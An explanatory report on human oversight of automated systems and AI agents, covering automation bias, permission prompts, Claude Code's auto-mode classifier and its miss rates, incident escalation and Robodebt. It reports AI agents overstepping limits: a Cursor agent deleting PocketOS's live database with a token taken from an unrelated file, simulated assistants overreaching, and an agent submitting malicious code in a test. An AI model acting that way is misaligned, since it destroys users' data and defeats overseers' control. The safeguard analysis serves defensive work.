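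Overriding a system can feel riskier than agreeing with it. If a reviewer pays a claim that the system refused and the claim turns out to be fraudulent, she has to explain her decision, whereas a wrongful refusal can be blamed on the system. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used software to sort unemployed people into groups that received different amounts of help. Advisers could formally override it, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or forbade this because they feared scrutiny from above. Sánchez notes that a doctor could be liable either for following a wrong recommendation or for ignoring a right one.

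Requiring a written reason only for overrides adds to this imbalance. The insurer could instead ask for a short reason with every decision, or praise reviewers for well-founded overrides that later turn out to be wrong.

### Loss of skill

People who rely on a system may become worse at the task without it. Sánchez found only one study that measured this directly among doctors. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI prompts. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

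The study was not randomised, so other changes could have contributed to the drop. For example, the patients whom doctors examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from those they examined before, or the season may have mattered. The drop remained after adjustment for some of these differences. Nobody yet knows whether it lasts, or whether the doctors had lost skill or were less careful without the prompts they had come to expect.

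If the effect is real, an organisation could lose its fallback without noticing. The insurer plans to send claims to reviewers when its model stops working, and they would then have to decide without its help. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related difficulty in 1983, and the EDPS quotes her. Managers install automation because it does a job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. They also leave the operator the tasks that the designers could not automate, which tend to be the hardest.

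### Does adding a person make a decision safe?

The EDPS lists twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight and illustrates each with a case or a study. Six of them are in this table:

| Assumption | Case | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The system will stay within the conditions it was built for | Tesla car on autopilot, 2016 | It failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the driver died |
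| Overseers have authority | School grades in England, 2020 | An advisory group had no power to change an algorithm that marked about 40% of students below their teachers' predictions |
| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Pilots lacked the information and training to override software that pushed the nose down, and two aircraft crashed |
| Oversight makes up for a poor system | IBM's Watson for Oncology | It recommended unsuitable cancer treatments, and many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge them |
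| Operators know what to do | Partner violence scores in the Basque Country, from 2010 | Judges and police reportedly had too little training to interpret the scores |
| Operators are able to do it | Uber's self-driving car, 2018 | The safety driver was watching a television show when the car killed a pedestrian |

The other six are that a system will hand over unusual cases, that it does not influence its overseer's judgment, that a process with a supervisor is not automated, that operators have a workable way to override the system, that explanations improve oversight, and that operators intend to prevent harm.

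The cases show that adding a person is not enough to make a decision safe. They can't be used to estimate how often oversight fails, because the EDPS chose them as failures and nobody writes up the many routine cases in which a reviewer corrects a mistake. MASAI is a fair counterexample to the idea that human oversight generally doesn't work. The list is most useful as a set of questions for an organisation to ask about its own reviewers. At the insurer, for instance, a reviewer may have full authority to override the system but no way to contact the airline.

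### Which remedies work?

The EDPS advises reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the system's, and there is some support for this from breast cancer screening. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without knowing the AI's result. If the AI gave a high risk score, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This method did better than two radiologists alone. Because the study both added the AI's opinion and hid it from the radiologists while they read, it does not show how much the hiding contributed.

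Researchers have extensively tested whether explanations help reviewers, with conflicting results. The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect on average. Their 2026 review found that people improved more on their unaided performance when the AI's answers came with explanations, but this could be because the explanations persuaded them to follow an AI that was usually right. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants, and simple explanations of wrong recommendations made their choices less accurate. It also cites work in which explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and the reward for accuracy was sufficient. An explanation probably helps if it makes the answer quicker to check. For example, the insurer's reviewer can check "refused because the delay was 2 hours 50 minutes" by looking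 up the delay, but she has no specific fact to look up if the explanation is only "refused because of the flight data".

*Planted errors.* Airport security software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments, then tells the screener whether she spotted them. The EDPS recommends the method as a way to keep people alert, but gives no figures for its effect. Whether or not it keeps reviewers alert, the method can measure their catch rate. If the insurer planted 100 wrong decisions a month among the escalated claims and reviewers caught 60, the true catch rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 50% and 70%. Reviewing the planted claims would cost €600 a month. Each of the twenty reviewers would see only about five of them a month, too few to judge anyone individually. The planted errors must be as hard to spot as real ones, which the insurer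 can arrange by copying mistakes found in its random audits. The software must also stop any planted claim from being paid.

The EDPS cites research showing that people who experience a system's failures during training become less prone to automation bias. General courses may not be enough. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training about AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong advice. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped.

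The legal scholar Johann Laux recommends term limits or rotation for people in supervisory roles, so that they do not grow too close to the organisation whose system they check. The EDPS repeats the proposal but gives no measurement of its effect. Rotating reviewers back to deciding claims unaided could preserve their skill. Sánchez proposes regular tests of unaided performance, but says the idea still needs testing.

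*Lighter workloads.* None of these studies tested whether reviewers catch more errors when only their workload is reduced, though it seems obvious that they would. MASAI's radiologists read 44% fewer images and missed no more cancers, but software had chosen what they read. The insurer could test this by giving randomly chosen reviewers ten minutes per claim instead of six and comparing how many planted errors each group catches.

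The EDPS also suggests having two people check important decisions, either one after the other or separately. Separate checks prevent the first reviewer's opinion from swaying the second. If each reviewer catches half the errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch three quarters. But with the same staff, the insurer could check only 550 of its most doubtful claims instead of 1,100. It would stop about 90 errors a day, compared with 93 when one person checks each claim. A second reviewer therefore makes sense mainly for claims where an error would be unusually costly.

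### Can oversight legitimise a flawed system?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect of them, so the policies provide a false sense of security and let governments adopt faulty or controversial algorithms by promising that someone will catch the mistakes. Officials and vendors can also shift responsibility to the front-line staff who do the checking.

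Green proposes moving the burden of proof to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all for that decision and present evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then be able to review the justification and evidence before the agency goes ahead.

Later work on oversight accepts much of Green's diagnosis. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, because it gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. They treat this mainly as a reason to design oversight better. The EDPS likewise says that oversight should complement testing and improvement of the system, and must not compensate for their absence. These proposals answer Green only if organisations create the conditions that reviewers need, and an organisation could easily promise those conditions and then provide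 too little time and too few staff.

Laux would build distrust into the institution, on the assumption that overseers may be biased or careless. He proposes that organisations justify each system in writing, involve several people in supervision and publish tests of how well the oversight performs. He also proposes that people affected by a decision be able to challenge it in court. In practice, these proposals are close to Green's.

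The trials weaken the first step of Green's argument as a general claim, because radiologists with AI support found more cancers than two radiologists without it. But the trials support his demand for evidence. A randomised trial in Sweden compared this arrangement with the existing one and showed that it worked, but a screening programme with different software or a different division of work might not get the same result. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* also makes the point that much depends on the tool and its place in the process.

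*Better together*, an article on the EU's AI law, connects human oversight with fairness in three ways: as protection from discrimination, as accountability and as empathy. The Joint Research Centre's experiment casts doubt on the first, but the other two can hold even if a reviewer finds no errors. A traveller stranded without her luggage may want someone to listen to her and answer for the refusal. That is a good reason for the insurer to employ a reviewer, but it should not count the reviewer as a check on the system until it has measured what the reviewer catches.

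## How do people supervise AI agents?

While a claims reviewer checks one finished decision at a time, an agent's supervisor sees a stream of small actions. Most are harmless, and the supervisor often can't tell from any one of them where the work is heading. Suppose an analyst at the hypothetical insurer asks an agent to merge duplicate customer records. The agent takes 200 actions, which include listing files, opening a database, writing a short program, testing it on a copy, and fixing a mistake before testing it again. If the analyst took 15 seconds to approve each action, she would spend 50 minutes on work she had delegated to save time. Every step could also look reasonable to her even if the program was merging the records of a father and son who share a name.

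People supervise AI agents less as tasks get harder. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found some human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

### What each safeguard protects against

Supervisors can act before the agent starts, while it works or after it finishes. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. They wanted efficient oversight and did not expect it to be perfect. Some, for instance, took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

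Six safeguards cover most of this work:

| Safeguard | What it protects against | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | One harmful action, before it happens | Harm the user doesn't recognise in a technical command |
| Plan approval | A misunderstood request or a bad approach | Actions that depart from the plan |
| Restricted access | Damage to anything the task doesn't require | Misuse of the access the agent does have |
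| Isolated environment | Damage to the rest of the computer or network | Damage to files inside it; leaks through permitted connections |
| Activity log | Harm that nobody can trace or explain later | Small errors in a long record; it prevents nothing by itself |
| Interruption | Further damage by an agent that has gone off course | Whatever happens before someone notices |

Limits on what an agent can access work even if nobody is watching, unlike permission prompts, which depend on a person's attention. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving harmful instructions to Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The agent carried them out in 24 of 25 trials. Keeping sensitive files out of the agent's reach would have helped, but checking its actions against the user's wishes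 would not have, because the instructions came from the user.

Isolation also means users have fewer questions to answer. When Anthropic confined Claude Code to a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections a program can use, permission prompts fell by 84%. The company went further with Claude Cowork, an agent for office workers, because it did not expect them to judge technical commands. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that can reach only the folders the user selects. As a result, corporate customers' security software could no longer monitor what the agent was doing. These customers can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

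One of three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but consequential errors when they read a detailed log of an agent's steps. The insurer's analyst would therefore do better to check the merged records directly, for example by looking up 50 pairs of customers that the agent combined.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching the safeguard to the action. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders should each have a procedure, though not necessarily the same one. For example, an agent might read records freely but need an analyst to approve its plan for merging them and to confirm the single step that changes the live database.

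### Do people read permission prompts?

Claude Code used to ask its user for approval before every command and file change, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August 2026, the company made "auto mode" the default on several plans. In this mode, a classifier (an AI model that sorts proposed actions into allowed and blocked) replaces most of the approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence for the change.

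Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them. The high approval rate does not prove that they were careless, since most commands are safe. The rejected plans show that the same kind of user will push back when asked a different question. A plan arrives once, before the work starts, and describes an approach the user may have opinions about. Users may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so the 39% does not measure how often they catch dangerous plans.

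To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier.

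The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier stopped 937, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a person had approved, while people blocked only six that it had allowed. The other combinations follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Person blocked** | 137 | 6 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 |

If an inattentive user had also checked everything the classifier let through, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. People caught about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed.

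Testers' catch rates also fell during long sessions, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, and it resembles the automation bias of reviewers who see mostly correct decisions. But some of the fall could arise because testers who click quickly get through more prompts, and so make up more of the later results.

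Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to justify a change it wanted to make. The testers had none of their own code at risk, and a developer who did might read more carefully. The planted commands may also have been easier for the classifier to catch than an agent's real mistakes, because they were unrelated to the task, while real mistakes usually grow out of the task and can look like part of it. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that the result probably still holds for routine prompts, but these limitations make both numbers poor estimates for any particular company.

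The company's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in experience or in the work they were doing.

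### When people stop more

An independent experiment found much higher catch rates. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond its assigned task, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions.

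Several differences from Anthropic's test could explain the higher rate. Participants saw at most 18 prompts, all in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, so they had reason to stay alert. The two studies also measure different things. For example, calling the airport to confirm a flight counted as overreach because nobody had asked for it, but most participants approved the call and some may have been glad of it.

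In a second group, an AI model reviewed each action and referred doubtful ones to the participant. It referred all seven cases of overreach, but participants approved 46% of them. The improved detection therefore did not improve protection, because participants could still approve the actions it caught. Claude Code's auto mode avoids this in most cases by blocking the action and having the agent look for another way.

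A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, with a choice of "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The share of overreach they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who were asked to approve every action. Choosing "ask" postpones the decision until the user is busy with something else. An insurer that knows its agent should never delete customer records should set that rule to "never".

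The wording of an approval prompt matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a program called "setup" doesn't show what the program contains. These are reports of damage, so they can't show how often prompts prevent it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that prompts clearly show an action's consequences and whether the user can undo it. It also suggests letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Otherwise, an agent refused permission to delete a file one way might try another, and the user would have to refuse again.

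### How the classifier decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process, which in outline works like this:

1. Routine, low-risk actions, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check.
2. A fast filter examines riskier actions and blocks anything doubtful.
3. A slower check reconsiders whatever the filter blocked. It works out what the action would really do and whether the user authorised it.
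4. If the action remains blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, it ends the session.

The last step interrupts the agent after repeated blocks, because these suggest that it is stuck or pushing towards something its user doesn't want. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to approve a bad action.

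Auto mode judges an agent's actions by what the user authorised, which is narrower than what might help with the task. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a software project. The agent prepared to delete branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Auto mode should block that deletion because the request was vague and the damage would be hard to undo.

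Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions for the launch in March 2026:

| Actions tested | Number | Fast filter alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from staff sessions | 10,000 | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real actions that exceeded the user's wishes | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

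Adding the slower check makes the tool much less annoying but somewhat less safe. In a task of 200 ordinary actions, the fast filter alone would wrongly block about 17, while both checks together would block fewer than one. However, the share of actions that exceed the user's permission and still get through more than doubles. This miss rate was measured on only 52 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission.

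*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate of 81%. The paper attributes the higher rate to the different kind of work.

The classifier missed 11% of the planted commands in the August study, but this does not show an improvement on 17%, because the commands were different. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, made a better comparison by testing the classifier with artificial attacks before and after Anthropic strengthened it. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never seen some of the attacks in the second round, so it could not have tuned the classifier to them.

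Whether these rates are good enough depends on what the classifier replaces. Stopping most dangerous actions is a clear gain for users who had switched off all checks. Anthropic accepts that auto mode may be worse than carefully reading every prompt, and in August the company still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Other vendors are making the same change. Cursor, which makes a rival programming agent, has introduced an "Auto-review" feature. Writing for the company, Gomes and McPeak argue that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts.

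### The PocketOS database

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, vehicles and payments. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted its live database. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described what happened the next day:

1. A Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It found that some login details did not match.
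2. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do.
3. It needed an access token, a digital key, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses.
4. It used the token to send one request to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The request deleted the live database and the backups stored with it. This took nine seconds.

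The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a backup that was three months old and helped the firms reconstruct the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the disruption lasted 30 hours.

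Written instructions did not prevent any of this. According to Crane, both Cursor's and PocketOS's rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user requested them, but no software enforced those rules when the agent contacted Railway. Nobody could realistically have interrupted the agent in nine seconds. A permission prompt might have helped, but the request identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers and did not show that it held live customer data.

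Access limits would have been more reliable. Railway's Abdelwahab confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token gave access to the entire account, the broadest level available. Crane complained that Railway did not offer narrower tokens. Abdelwahab replies that it did, but admits that the choice was not obvious when creating a token. A token limited to the staging environment could not have deleted the live database. But the actual token was for managing web addresses, and if those belonged to the live service, PocketOS would have needed a token that could change addresses but not delete storage. Running the agent in an isolated environment without the file containing the token would have prevented the deletion in either case.

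Railway's website already let customers undo a deletion within 48 hours, but requests sent directly by software took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to those requests and to the deletion of backups. The delay protects against mistakes by people as well as agents, and it works even if every earlier safeguard fails. A separate backup that the token could not access would have protected PocketOS in much the same way.

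In July 2026, a human reviewer rejected a malicious code change that an AI agent had submitted to a public software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* warns that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

### How much autonomy users grant

Users were giving up step-by-step approval well before auto mode became the default. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Anthropic reported that by August, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Nearly half of active users had written standing rules that let some commands run without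 a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

The default has since moved the same way. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that newer versions start in auto mode on every plan, and in late October Anthropic was extending the mode to most of its other Claude apps.

Experienced users interrupted the agent more often than new users did, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic interprets the difference as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. It also acknowledges that experienced users may set harder tasks, which would need more intervention anyway.

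Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A user is unlikely to watch a screen for that long. The agent can help by stopping to ask questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though this doesn't show that it stopped at the right moments.

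Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent taking 1,000 actions a day would take about eight irreversible ones. Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions, and it sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true share involving a person is probably lower. The data cover one vendor's models in late 2025 and early 2026.

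Almost half of these actions were in software engineering, where watching and intervening are comparatively easy because developers can run the code and compare versions before releasing it. An insurer whose agent writes to claimants has fewer ways to test the output. The insurer can let the agent draft letters without interruption, but it should hold them until someone has checked them, because nobody can recall a letter once the claimant has read it.

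## Who must act when the system itself is at fault?

Holding back a wrong letter protects one claimant, but if the system caused the mistake, every later claimant gets the same letter until someone with authority changes or stops the system. Incident escalation brings the fault to that person. It often has to start outside the review team, because a fault that affects hundreds of people can look like a one-off mistake to each employee who sees it.

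### Forty wrong refusals a day

In the earlier example, an airline's new flight numbers lead the hypothetical insurer's system to refuse 40 valid claims a day. Reviewers see almost none of these refusals apart from the two or so in the daily audit. Twenty reviewers share the audit, so each sees one about every ten days, corrects it and moves on.

Suppose that one in ten of the refused travellers complains, typically a week after the refusal. That adds four complaints a day about an airline that normally gets one every two days. A dozen clerks share the complaints, so none of them sees a pattern either. But software that adds up the past week's complaints about each airline would show this airline's total rising from three or four to about eleven within two days of the first extra complaints.

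By the tenth morning, when a clerk reads that total, about 370 wrong refusals have gone out. The audit would have found about six of the errors in the first three days, before any of these travellers complained, but nobody was counting audit errors by airline.

### From the first alarm to closure

The insurer should decide in advance how to rank faults and who leads the response. It might use three levels of severity:

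| Level | Example | Who leads | First decision due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Flight data arrives late, but the decisions are right | Engineer on call | Next working day |
| Serious | Wrong refusals for one airline, which money can put right | The system's owner | Within an hour |
| Critical | Harm to very many people, harm that nobody can undo, or a rule that may be unlawful | Senior manager on duty | Within 15 minutes, with the system stopped in the meantime |

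The person who raises the alarm rarely knows how far the fault extends, so the first severity ranking should reflect the harm the fault could plausibly be doing. The leader can lower the ranking later. If the leader misses the deadline, the alarm should pass to another named person.

The owner is one employee, here the head of claims, who answers for the system's results. Vincze (2026), in *Who's in control of your business?*, argues that every AI tool needs a named owner with the power to suspend it. Vincze runs a company that sells AI governance services, but this case supports his argument, since another 80 travellers would have their claims wrongly refused if the owner had to wait two days for a committee. One person should be able to stop the system, but two should be needed to restart it, because restarting too early repeats the harm, whereas a needless stop only delays claims for a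 few hours.

On the tenth day, the response might go like this:

1. **9:00 a.m.** The clerk opens three of the complaints and sees that the flight on each boarding pass differs from the one the system checked. She reports a serious incident.
2. **9:30 a.m.** The owner holds all unsent refusals for the airline and directs its new claims to reviewers. A rollback would not help, because the earlier version would look up the same wrong flights.
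3. **11:00 a.m.** Engineers trace the fault to a table of flight numbers from an outside data company. The owner asks that company for a corrected table and a list of other airlines with the same problem.
4. **By 5:00 p.m.** Engineers list every claim the fault affected. Compliance staff decide whether the insurer has to inform a regulator.
5. **Within two days.** The insurer writes to all 370 travellers, including those who never complained. It tells them that their refusal was probably wrong and that they don't need to reapply.
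6. **Within two weeks.** Reviewers recheck the claims, which takes 37 hours, and the insurer pays about €74,000.
7. **Within a month.** The owner completes a written review. The incident closes when a fresh audit of the airline's claims finds a normal error rate and someone outside the claims department agrees.

The review should explain why the insurer took nine days to notice, and give each change a responsible person and a date. The obvious change here is to count audit errors by airline.

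### Who does what

| Role | What they are likely to know | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Front-line staff | What claimants tell them, and odd details in single cases | Report a suspicion without having to prove it |
| System's owner | What the system is for and how many errors are acceptable | Rank the incident, stop the system, propose the restart |
| Technical staff | Versions, data and records | Find the cause, list the affected cases, test the repair |
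| Risk and compliance staff | Legal duties and earlier incidents | Challenge the owner's ranking, approve the restart, deal with regulators |
| Senior management | Budgets and the effects on other departments | Provide staff and money, settle disputes between the owner and compliance |
| Outside supplier | Changes to its own model or data | Announce changes, answer within an agreed time |

Automation can remove the people who used to raise the alarm. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how, when front-line staff apply a bad rule, they hear at once from the customers it upsets and can tell their managers. When software makes the decisions, management instructs developers, who may not know the business and don't deal with customers. At the insurer, the complaints clerks are now the employees closest to claimants, so they need a direct route to the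 owner.

Frimpong (2026) argues in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* that adding overseers can also make matters worse. Under regulatory pressure, organisations add committees and compliance functions, which can scatter authority and slow escalation. Meanwhile, practical control moves to suppliers, although the organisation remains accountable. Frimpong has no data to test this hypothesis, but it is still a good reason to ask what each new committee would have the authority to decide. No internal committee can solve the insurer's dependence on its data company, so the contract should require notice of changes and a quick response to incidents.

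### Keeping the organisation in the loop

In 2023, Herrmann and Pfeiffer proposed "keeping the organisation in the loop" as well as the individual reviewer, meaning that the people around an AI system should interpret its results together and change how they work. Herrmann (2026) develops this idea in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* with ten patterns drawn from case studies, in which specialists discuss the output of predictive maintenance software, adapt their procedures and refine the system's rules.

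This also lets corrections outlast the case that prompted them. In his earlier chapter, Herrmann separates intervening, which changes one case or lasts for a limited time, from reconfiguring the system. If users have to intervene repeatedly, he thinks the organisation should reconfigure or replace the system. An insurer's reviewer who overrides a refusal has intervened, but the next traveller still gets the wrong answer. If reviewers, clerks and an engineer spent half an hour a week comparing overrides and complaints, they could also spot faults that fit none of the categories the software counts.

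Herrmann offers the patterns as possible variations, not best practice, and does not measure whether they reduce errors. He also warns that management's rules take effect only as far as they become everyday habits, so a weekly meeting that nobody has time to attend would change nothing.

Appeals and complaints are the easiest place to start. If the insurer pays only the 37 travellers who complain about the renumbered flights, the other 333 go unpaid. If it treats the first few successful complaints as evidence about similar cases, it can find all 370. Someone should record why each appeal succeeded, search for other decisions with the same cause and send the result to the owner. Making appeals difficult harms the person who gives up and also deprives the organisation of a warning.

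### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented case of an organisation correcting individual decisions on appeal without fixing the fault in the system. The official inquiry, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, described the scheme as "a system of business rules" and "extremely rigid". The scheme did not use AI that learned from data.

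The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by Catherine Holmes, investigated how the scheme began and why it lasted. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains how the scheme calculated debts. The Department of Human Services compared the income welfare recipients had declared with the pay their employers had reported to the tax office. If a recipient did not explain a difference, or confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread the reported pay evenly over the fortnights in the employer's stated period, often a whole year. It then treated any fortnight with too much averaged income as an overpayment.

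A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and receive a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Her pay for the year would be A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. If an income of A$1,000 a fortnight were enough to cancel her benefit, the department would use that average to claim back all 13 payments, or A$6,500, and add a 10% penalty. She would not owe any of this money, because the law based her benefit on what she earned in each fortnight.

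Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 such differences a year, and asked employers for details when they could not resolve them. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week and left recipients to prove they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. Trials in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of people made contact. The department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters to force people to respond online. This saved staff time but also cut off a source of complaints.

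Warnings came from many directions:

- **Late 2014.** Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not comply with the law. The following March, officials prepared a cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging and stated that no new law was necessary.
- **December 2016 and January 2017.** News media reported demonstrably wrong debts, distress and a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service explained the errors in a letter to the minister. Ministers defended the scheme.
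- **Mid-2017.** Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who had warned that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people, retired after nobody heeded her, as The Canberra Times reports.
- **August 2018.** Outside solicitors advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible. The Department of Social Services neither had the advice finalised nor acted on it.
- **September 2019.** The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. The government stopped relying on it two months later.

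Recipients also won appeals at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which set aside debts because averaging could not prove what someone had earned. The Department of Human Services followed the tribunal's directions in each case but kept using the same calculation for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish these first-level rulings, which made them easier to ignore.

Escalation therefore failed even though staff had detected the fault, because those who noticed it could not stop the scheme and those who could stop it wanted the savings. The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. An outside check failed too. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, concluded in April 2017 that the system raised accurate debts, after officials gave him a poorly supported legal opinion and a false account of the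 2014 advice. Ministers then cited his report against their critics. Australia had plenty of oversight bodies, as Frimpong's hypothesis would predict, but deception did more damage here than confusion about who was in charge.

The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) puts the scheme's net cost to the government at A$565 million.

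The insurer therefore needs more than a named owner. If the head of claims has a savings target, compliance staff must be able to take an alarm to senior management without her consent, and to the board if senior managers share the target. Several of the commission's 57 recommendations have the same purpose. Significant tribunal rulings should be published and brought to the attention of top officials, and departments should, within three months, either finalise draft legal advice or record why they have not. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, expects the reforms to protect individual rights better but to do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

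Robodebt's flaw was simple enough to explain with one student's payslips, yet stopping the scheme still took years. A similar fault in a model that learned its rules from data would probably be harder to prove.

### The moral crumple zone

After an incident, managers may blame the employee nearest to it, even if she had little control over what happened. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an employee in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame and protect the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to handle a confusing situation. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' mistakes.

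If the insurer disciplined a reviewer who had approved one of the wrong refusals, the faulty table would still be in place, and her colleagues would learn to keep quiet about their own mistakes. She had six minutes for the case, her screen showed a flight record that matched the system's decision, and nobody had told her about the new flight numbers.

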